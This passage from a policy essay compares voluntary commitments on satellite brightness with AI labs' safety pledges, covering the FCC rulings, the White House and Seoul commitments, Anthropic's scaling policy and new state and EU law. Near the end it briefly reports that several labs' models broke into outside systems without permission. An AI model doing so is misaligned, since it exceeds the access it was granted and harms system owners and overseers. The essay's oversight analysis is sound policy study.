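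The FCC did not require Reflect Orbital to have an agreement with the NSF. The company had told the FCC that it would coordinate with NASA and the NSF and work with other astronomers on their concerns, and the general clause makes this a term of the licence. But unlike SpaceX's 2022 condition, the clause does not require the company to seek a written agreement or to report each year on what it has done.

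The International Astronomical Union had asked for five firmer conditions:

- measurements of how the mirror scatters light, with estimates of how much it brightens the sky at different distances from the beam
- a workable plan for controlling where the beam points throughout the mission
- no beam within 160 km of any observatory on an international list
- a plan for publishing where the mirror will point, so that amateur astronomers can protect their eyes
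- continued consultation with the NSF and the American Astronomical Society

The 160 km distance comes from geometry. Air scatters light much more strongly below an altitude of about 30 km. From 160 km away, a column of light that high reaches only about 10 degrees above the horizon, which is lower than most telescopes point.

The FCC called these conditions "redundant" because Reflect Orbital had already committed to coordinate with astronomers, but only the last one was redundant. A promise to discuss exclusion zones leaves their size open, while a ban within 160 km would have required a specific result that anyone near an observatory could check. Astronomers complained that their talks with the company had not given them the information they needed. The FCC replied that the talks were at an early stage and that adding conditions would "prejudge the success of the discussions", but a condition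 is most useful when talks fail.

The two sides also disagreed about the risk of eye injuries. Reflect Orbital said the satellite could injure only someone who looked straight at it through a telescope with a lens wider than 12 inches (30 cm), and the FCC considered the risk extremely small. The American Astronomical Society replied that many amateurs and students use telescopes of that size, and that earlier peer-reviewed calculations appeared to contradict the 12-inch figure.

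### November 2026: a million data centres

On 25 November the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for a million satellites, less than ten months after the company applied. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the decision a "historic first" and said that Starmind and its competitors would extend the US lead in superintelligence (Smith 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). According to Smith, the agency ruled that any effects on astronomy or the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It had taken the same view of its powers in July when considering a single satellite.

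The licence sets dates by which SpaceX has to launch:

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit |
|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding radio frequencies they don't use. But the second deadline requires SpaceX alone to reach, by 2035, the maximum number of satellites that Hainaut recommends for all operators combined. To meet the third, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day for three years, not counting replacements. SpaceX is relying on Starship, its reusable rocket, and may never reach these numbers. The deadlines still push it to build a larger fleet, and Smith reports no condition requiring or encouraging fainter satellites.

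SpaceX's obligations to astronomers over Starmind therefore depend mainly on its own statements. In its March filing, SpaceX told the FCC that it was coordinating with the NSF, NASA and the Rubin Observatory. If the Starmind licence contains the same general clause as the January and July licences, SpaceX has to keep doing so. SpaceX described magnitude 7 as a goal, so the clause would require it to pursue magnitude 7 but not to reach it. Its 2022 agreement with the NSF was for second-generation Starlinks, which are much closer to the Earth than most of the planned data centres.

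The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. It argued that the FCC has to consider optical and infrared astronomy as long as no other licensing agency can. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reports that the society was still warning the public about the fleet a week later.

### Is the FCC right about its powers?

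The FCC set out its legal argument most fully in the Reflect Orbital decision. Congress gave the agency power over radio transmission and the equipment used for it, and courts have held that its public interest test does not give it unlimited authority to regulate. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down FCC rules for cable television because the agency lacked the authority to make them. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the FCC could not dictate how television sets handle a programme after receiving it. The agency also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If the FCC had imposed a brightness limit, SpaceX or Reflect Orbital could have challenged it in court with a fair chance of winning.

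The FCC also has practical arguments on its side. Its staff are experts on radio, not telescopes. It wrote that new duties for a whole industry should normally come from a general rule on which everyone can comment, because conditions set one licence at a time may treat similar companies differently. The services also benefit places without good internet access, and in its January decision the FCC cited letters from a rural health charity and a council of Alaskan tribes, among others, as evidence of what Starlink has done there. US law also makes it national policy to encourage new communications technologies and puts the burden of proof on those who oppose them.

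The agency's own record weakens its case. In January it wrote that it was still monitoring Starlink's effects on astronomy as part of its duty to serve the public interest. In July it wrote that the public interest test did not allow conditions on a satellite's mirror. Congress had not changed the test in between, and the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright* a year and a half before the January statement.

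The two decisions could be consistent, because a Starlink satellite is communications equipment, while Earendil-1 uses radio only to control a mirror and send back data. But this distinction would mean the FCC can regulate Starlink's reflections, and the agency has not said clearly whether it can. It may settle this when it decides on the 14,988 Starlink satellites it deferred.

The comparison with space debris is harder for the FCC to answer. The Communications Act does not mention debris either, but the agency has regulated it since 2004, on the grounds that collisions threaten satellites and therefore the use of radio. Reflected light does not interfere with radio, so the FCC can distinguish the two. But the debris rules show it has been willing to interpret its powers broadly when the harm falls on satellite operators.

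On balance, the FCC's reading of the law is defensible, and the astronomers are right that it leaves no US agency required to consider the light from a million satellites before they launch. Even the promises that bind companies through the general clause have become less secure. If the FCC has no authority over a mirror, a company accused of breaking its promise to astronomers could argue that the FCC has no authority to enforce that promise. Only Congress could clearly resolve this, by giving the power to the FCC or another body.

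### The search for another lever

Astronomers and their allies had tried the courts first. The International Dark-Sky Association challenged the 2022 licence under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study significant environmental effects before they act. The FCC had left open whether the act applies in space, and found a review unnecessary even if it does. The appeals court upheld this approach in 2024. The FCC used it again in January 2026 for the additional 7,500 Starlinks, and both times SpaceX's voluntary promises helped the company avoid a review.

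By July the FCC had a second argument, which did not depend on promises. It wrote that the act covers only the effects of what an agency itself approves, and that it was approving the use of radio frequencies, so it did not have to study the mirror. The agency relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a railway in Utah, which narrowed what agencies have to review. It has also proposed explicitly excluding satellites from environmental review.

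The dark-sky case may still help astronomers show that they have the right to sue. To sue, a group has to show that its members would suffer an injury. The American Astronomical Society cited the 2024 decision to argue that reflected light injures its members in their work and their enjoyment of the sky. The FCC declined to rule on that point because it had already rejected the society's other arguments. The society could still make the argument in court.

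The society's petitions against Reflect Orbital and Starmind both failed. The Argentine and Spanish astronomical societies also tried to petition against Reflect Orbital, but the FCC treated their documents as informal objections because they lacked the required paperwork. Still, the opposition probably helped to produce the only astronomy terms in the licence, which are weak. Reflect Orbital made commitments in its reply to the objections and at a meeting with FCC staff a month later, and the FCC later relied on those commitments.

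Congress has been debating how to license satellites faster. The American Astronomical Society wrote a letter about automatic approvals in one bill, the SAT Streamlining Act. If an application is approved because a deadline has passed, the FCC does not have to answer objections or explain its decision. The bill would therefore weaken the licensing process, one of the few places where astronomers can put a company's promises on the record.

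The FCC has been moving in the same direction with its own rules. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a draft published on 1 July for a vote three weeks later, would create a "licensing assembly line" in which applicants certify that they meet standard criteria. The agency would presume that applications meeting those criteria are in the public interest and would concentrate on the parts that do not meet them. Most licences would last 20 years instead of the usual 15, so astronomers would have fewer chances to object at renewal.

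The draft's summary of the main changes does not include a brightness assessment, which the American Astronomical Society had supported in February. A very bright satellite could therefore get through the process as easily as a faint one. The draft would, however, require operators to share satellite location data to prevent collisions, and astronomers could also benefit if they get access to it.

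The FCC told astronomers that general duties belong in general rules, not in one company's licence. It was about to vote on the most thorough revision of its satellite rules in years, but its view of its own authority left little room for a brightness rule there either. One commenter on Reflect Orbital had asked the FCC to commit to developing brightness standards through a rulemaking, and the agency declined that request along with the others.

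The Office of Space Commerce, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), has offered a different route. It proposes to certify new kinds of space activity that no other agency regulates. Zhang reports that the head of the office, Taylor Jordan, told a House committee in July that it intends to consider light pollution and effects on astronomy. Jordan cited Reflect Orbital as an example of the gap that the process would fill.

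This would at least give one agency the task of looking at reflected light. But certification would be voluntary, so a company that expects a refusal could choose not to apply. Certification would matter more if customers, insurers or investors required it. It is also unclear whether it would cover ordinary communications satellites, which make up most of those in orbit but are neither new nor unlicensed.

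### Operators that never signed

A coordination agreement binds only the company that signed it. Astronomers could once expect that a new US operator would have to negotiate with the NSF to satisfy the FCC, as SpaceX and Amazon did. After the decisions of July and November, they cannot count on that. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies that plan data centres in orbit. Five, including SpaceX, are American and will need FCC licences. The NSF can still invite the other four American companies to sign, but they could refuse without obvious risk to their licence applications.

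Foreign operators need the FCC's permission only if they want to serve customers in the United States. The operators of Qianfan and Guowang have no obligations to the NSF, and the IAU's brightness limit is only a recommendation for them. They have to follow the treaty rules for the protected radio bands, and China has to supervise them under the Outer Space Treaty, but neither obligation covers visible light. A brightness limit in European law could cover some foreign fleets if it applied to every company that sells satellite services in Europe, but it would not cover a fleet that serves only its home market.

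These fleets could undo much of what other operators achieve. The first Guowang satellites were about 11 times as bright as the limit allows while they were climbing. If all 13,000 planned satellites stay that bright, they will reflect as much light as 143,000 satellites that just meet the limit in the same orbits.

US officials can use this as an argument against strict rules at home. The FCC described a "geopolitical race" in space when it approved Reflect Orbital's mirror, and a duty that falls only on US companies could put them at a disadvantage. But for now, a US limit would cover most of the problem even if no other country followed, because Starlink alone makes up about two-thirds of active satellites and Starmind more than half of those planned.

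The weaker threat of regulation also affects companies that did sign. The chance of a binding US rule, one factor in the model of why firms sign, has fallen sharply since 2022, while dimming satellites has the same drawbacks as before. SpaceX has not renounced its promises, but it has less to fear from the FCC. Whether it accepts those drawbacks on its next design now depends more on its concern for its reputation and how much it values a dark sky.

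## What AI labs have promised, kept and withdrawn

AI labs have already had to choose, as SpaceX must now, whether to keep a costly promise once the threat of regulation has faded. They made their first joint promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

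The three-page White House document contains eight commitments. The first two concern testing models before release and sharing information about dangers. Two more concern security, including the protection of model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model. The other four concern public trust, and include marking AI-generated images and sound and researching social harms.

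The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company whose next model merely matched GPT-4 could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. The September version closed this gap by comparing each new model with the best one its own developer had made.

### From the White House to Seoul

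A larger and more international group of 16 companies, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had risen to 20 by February 2025.

Parts of the Seoul text repeat the White House list almost word for word, but it adds two promises. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, setting out which severe dangers it tests for, what it will do if it finds them, and the thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

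The table sorts the main promises in both documents by the kind of duty they create.

| Document | What the companies promised | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | Result |
| White House | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find faults | Result |
| White House | Work with industry peers "as appropriate" on ways to identify AI-generated content | Effort |
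| White House | "Empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" | Effort |
| Both | "Work toward information sharing" | Effort |
| Both | "Invest in cybersecurity" to protect model weights | Effort |
| Seoul | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Result |
| Seoul | Stop if a model's risks cannot be kept below the threshold | Result |

The labs promised more results than SpaceX did on brightness, but several of their promises don't specify what counts as meeting them. For example, a company can meet the promise of external red-teaming by hiring one outside tester for a week. The promise to stop is the strictest, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. This is like each satellite operator choosing its own brightness limit and measuring whether its satellites stay below it.

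Neither document appointed anyone to check compliance. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

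The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored those 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not by itself mean that a company broke its promise. But SaferAI also found that the companies generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development, which is close to the central promise they had made.

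### How many White House promises left a public trace

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched for documents that the 16 companies had themselves published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if its public documents showed that the answer was yes.

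The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The table gives results for some of the highest- and lowest-scoring questions and a few in between.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
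| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Cover all the listed dangers in red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

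Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards a company for describing what its model can do. Joining a forum takes little effort, and every company got that point by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the next point, because the team found no clear evidence that consortium members shared information about risks.

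Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper's summary gives the average as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. Only 17% is consistent with the other details. The five remaining companies could each have earned points on at most two of the three questions, for a total of 10 points out of 48, or 21%. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft at two points each and the other two at one, the average is 17%.

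A zero may mean that the company did nothing, or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its most valuable files. The 53% therefore measures disclosure more directly than conduct. Still, each of the three security questions was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

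Some other scores are too generous. The commitment on marking AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that make no such models got full marks. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%. The team also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

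A promise about a number is far easier to check than a promise about "advancing privacy". The two scorers had the same text and could read the same documents, but they agreed on only 76% of their first judgements, and much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording. The two teams that measured Starlink's brightness, by contrast, got nearly the same results.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of this gap probably arose because the promises suited some businesses better than others. The White House asked the same of companies that build frontier models and companies that mostly use other firms' models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name the companies they are meant for and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest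 that companies publish a report six months after signing, which would have been a modest addition in 2023, comparable to the annual report the FCC required of SpaceX.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains how the original worked. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach the next level and Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, the company had to stop.

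Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to keep them safe. This bound Anthropic to a result rather than to best efforts, and it was an unusually expensive commitment for a company that makes its money by selling its latest models. It did not depend on competitors making the same promise. Later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, but it would then have to admit the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

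Anthropic had also loosened its requirements before. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude the most sophisticated attacks by insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic met the revised standard, and it put extra safeguards on the model before it was certain the model needed them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would no longer keep that promise, even if a model's development went beyond its safety measures.

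Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves many of the strictest safeguards into a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". Anthropic thinks all developers should adopt these safeguards, but it no longer promises to adopt all of them alone. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains what is left of its promise to pause. Anthropic will delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The promise does not apply if rivals are level with it.

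In exchange, Anthropic took on more reporting duties. It has to publish risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why, and outside experts review some of them. It released a redacted report in August 2026. It also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with goals for its safety work, and grades its own progress towards them. Publishing the risk reports is a duty of result that anyone can check, while the roadmap is closer to a duty of effort.

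| | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause or delay | Delay only if Anthropic leads and the risk is significant |
| Strictest safeguards | Required of Anthropic | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Dependence on rivals | None at first, later an escape clause | Built into the promise |
| Published reports | Fewer and less regular | Regular risk reports, some with outside review |

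Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026, and a fourth took effect on 8 July, making nine in less than three years. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but anyone who relies on the policy has to keep checking which promises are still in it.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the revision. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent.

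Anthropic had committed to more than its competitors, then moved back towards a position they already held. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of safeguards depends partly on whether other developers adopt them too.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI almost daily, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Mowshowitz also describes a practical worry that if Anthropic cannot make such a commitment, other companies have little reason to try.

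Withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. Anthropic would have broken its old policy if it had moved to the next level without the required safeguards while the policy was in force. Critics mainly complain that it changed the rule instead. But a promise to pause is useful only when the company has strong reasons not to pause. If the company can cancel the promise then, outsiders gain little beyond a warning.

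The argument about careless rivals may well be correct, since one company's pause could achieve little if several others are only months behind. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could expect them to keep going. The argument is therefore a good reason not to make an unconditional promise, but a weaker reason to abandon one after more than two years of credit for it. The lack of regulation is a more convincing reason, because Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how little the US government would do.

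The dispute resumed on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

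The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival lab xAI. This breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as the view of one camp, though some signatories may object more to Anthropic's influence than to its safety record.

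The statement is right that the pledges became weaker, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced on its website along with the full text. The accusation also had no visible effect on the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest first sale of shares by any company.

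### The delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

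According to the essay, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow down the loop in which each model helps to build a stronger successor. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage about the delay. One commenter there pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

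These measures are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do things that hurt its business. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks.

The effect on the world is probably much smaller, because other developers are continuing and so are Anthropic's smaller experiments. This fits the company's February argument that one lab cannot slow the field alone.

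Outsiders also cannot verify the delay the way they can verify a satellite's brightness. Anthropic had not published a start date for pretraining, so only the company knows what the schedule would otherwise have been. The 14-day wait would be easier to audit because it has a fixed length and a clear starting point, but an auditor would need access to the company's internal records.

Anthropic may be arranging such access. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow down, and Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. By November it had begun working with them, which makes this specific commitment the clearest case of a kept promise in Anthropic's recent record.

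The delay did not restore the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. Anthropic chose to delay voluntarily, and nothing in the essay obliges it to delay the model after next. The delay resembles SpaceX's mirror film, a real measure that SpaceX may stop using whenever it likes.

Amodei would accept a much longer wait if the law required it of every lab. The essay proposes legislation under which a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait. The difference is a rough measure of how much less a company will commit to when its competitors don't have to follow the same rule.

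Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's strategy, which he hopes will start a "race to the top" in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that a company that stays at the front to lead this race also speeds up the race to superintelligence. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

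### Which promises have become law

California was the first US state to require the labs' frameworks by law. Its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

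Under California's SB 53, as under the FCC's licence condition, the state enforces the company's promise but lets the company decide most of what it promises. A lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did not prevent the change because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the separate framework it keeps for complying with the law. Even if the promise had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by explaining why.

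New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. GovAI writes that the labs' frameworks were a foundation for the two state laws and the EU's AI Act.

The EU goes further, and since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out in detail how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

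| Promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Required by the code, which also gives the regulator access |
| Report on each new model | Publish a report at release | Send a report to the regulator |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required |
| Protect model weights | Describe the measures in the framework | Required |
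| Let outsiders test models | Describe whether and how | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Stop if the risk is too high | No general duty | Under the code, continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

The promise to pause has survived in the code listed in the last row. A company that signed the code may continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable by criteria it set out beforehand. The company still makes the judgement, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now ask for the reasoning and impose a fine. So although Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise in February 2026, it remained bound in Europe to a similar one, with more freedom to decide what counts as too dangerous.

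No federal law in the United States does the same. In 2025, an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, without setting any federal rules, failed. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. The proposal is an outline, and the three bills that Mowshowitz lists as Amodei's current requests to Congress would not make any of the labs' safety promises binding. Those bills aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China.

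The White House has preferred a new round of promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page text. It says that companies should set up four layers of control:

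- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments. Most of it consists of duties of result, since a company either has an external auditor or does not. It also responds to real failures. In the preceding months, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems without permission. But the auditors report to the company's board, not the public, so researchers who want to score the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the first commitments will again depend on what the companies choose to publish.

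The accord creates no legal duties. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, roughly the same position as the White House commitments three years earlier.

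## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The satellite case supports an argument about voluntary commitments that rests on four premises:

1. Firms keep promises that cost them little.
2. They keep costly promises while a regulator may act, and tend to drop them when the threat fades.
3. A limit on each unit protects less as the number of units grows.
4. Outside measurement exposes a broken promise but does not cure it.

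If all four are true of AI, the labs' commitments will fail where people need them most. The most valuable promises are expensive to keep, the threat of a federal law in the United States is weak, and the use of AI is growing fast. But one industry with one dominant firm is limited evidence for a general rule. The labs' record since 2023 is a second test.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

The White House commitments mostly fit the first premise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but only one gave public evidence of a programme against insider threats.

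Companies did not always keep promises that cost little, though. None of the 16 companies had public evidence of helping citizens understand the technology, which a large company could do for very little money. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework ten months after the deadline, although a framework is only a document. The promises with the best record also benefited the firm. Keeping beams away from radio telescopes let SpaceX sell its service nearby, and a report on a model's abilities helps to advertise the model. Firms seem to keep promises when the benefits to them cover the cost, and may neglect even low-cost promises that don't benefit them.

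The satellite evidence on costly promises has two weaknesses. Amazon and AST SpaceMobile, like SpaceX, needed the FCC's approval, yet they built brighter satellites than SpaceX's ordinary ones. And the FCC said only in 2026 that it has no authority over reflected light, so it is too early to tell whether SpaceX will now make less effort to dim its satellites.

Anthropic provides a better test because it made similar promises with and without a regulator to enforce them. In February 2026 it withdrew its own promise to pause, but it remained bound by a similar one in Europe. The European promise is easier to keep because Anthropic sets the criteria, so the regulator may not be the only reason that promise remained in force.

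Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 counts against the second premise, because no regulator had required it. Reputation, the wish to influence other labs and real concern about the risks can all lead a company to do something expensive. But Anthropic knew what the delay would cost when it made that choice. A standing promise to pause is harder to keep because the company has to accept a cost it cannot foresee.

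### Limits on each model

Most limits on AI also apply to one unit at a time. A lab tests each new model against the thresholds in its safety framework, and California's law requires a report on each new frontier model. Neither the framework nor the law limits how many copies of a model may run or how many tasks they may do.

Suppose a model causes one serious accident per million tasks on average. At a million tasks a day, it causes one accident a day, and at 100 million tasks a day, it causes 100. To keep the number at one, the developer would have to make the model 100 times more reliable, just as each satellite would have to be 100 times fainter if the fleet grew to 100 times its size.

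The risk also adds up across labs. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of passing its safety tests with a catastrophic flaw, and five labs each release four models a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one flawed model gets through in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is invented, but the example shows how a risk that each lab considers small can become large for everyone else.

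However, a single AI model could cause some kinds of disaster on its own, for example by teaching people to make a biological weapon, whereas a satellite that breaks the brightness limit adds only one more bright trail to the sky. A limit on each model makes sense for dangers that a single model can cause, provided that every capable developer observes it.

### What measurement has changed

Outsiders have had little visible effect on the labs' most demanding promises. The White House accord of 2026 did not provide for the public compliance reports that Wang and colleagues had called for, and the statement against Anthropic did not deter investors.

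But the fourth premise is too pessimistic about faults that a company can fix cheaply. SpaceX wrote a software fix for the radio spikes that the Green Bank tests revealed, though it has been much slower to reduce the brightness of its satellites. Measurement helps most when a company is willing to act but lacks information.

### Four differences

Anyone with a suitable camera can photograph a satellite, but outsiders cannot see a training run or test a model that a lab keeps to itself. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model it had begun training on 28 August had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. A check that begins when a model goes on sale would miss everything the lab had done with it before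 then.

This makes voluntary promises weaker for AI than for satellites, unless the promise includes access for outsiders. But inspectors with access might learn more about a lab than astronomers can learn about SpaceX. Labs keep detailed digital records of what their computers do, and an auditor could use them to check how much computing power went to safety research. This would test some promises about effort, which astronomers cannot do for satellite operators from the ground.

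Harm to astronomy is usually easier to undo than the worst harm from AI. Astronomers can often repeat a spoiled exposure, unless they were watching a brief event such as a stellar explosion, and dead satellites in low orbits fall back to Earth within years. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the lab cannot get the copies back, and no one can reverse a death. SpaceX could try dark paint, then visors, then mirror film, because each failure did limited damage. Labs cannot safely learn about the worst dangers by trial and error, so they need checks before release, and sometimes before training.

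AI labs have a motive for caution that SpaceX lacks. A spoiled image at the Rubin Observatory does SpaceX no harm, while an AI catastrophe could ruin the lab that caused it and injure its own staff. This should make a lab more careful, but probably not careful enough, because the lab keeps the profit from moving faster while most of the risk falls on other people.

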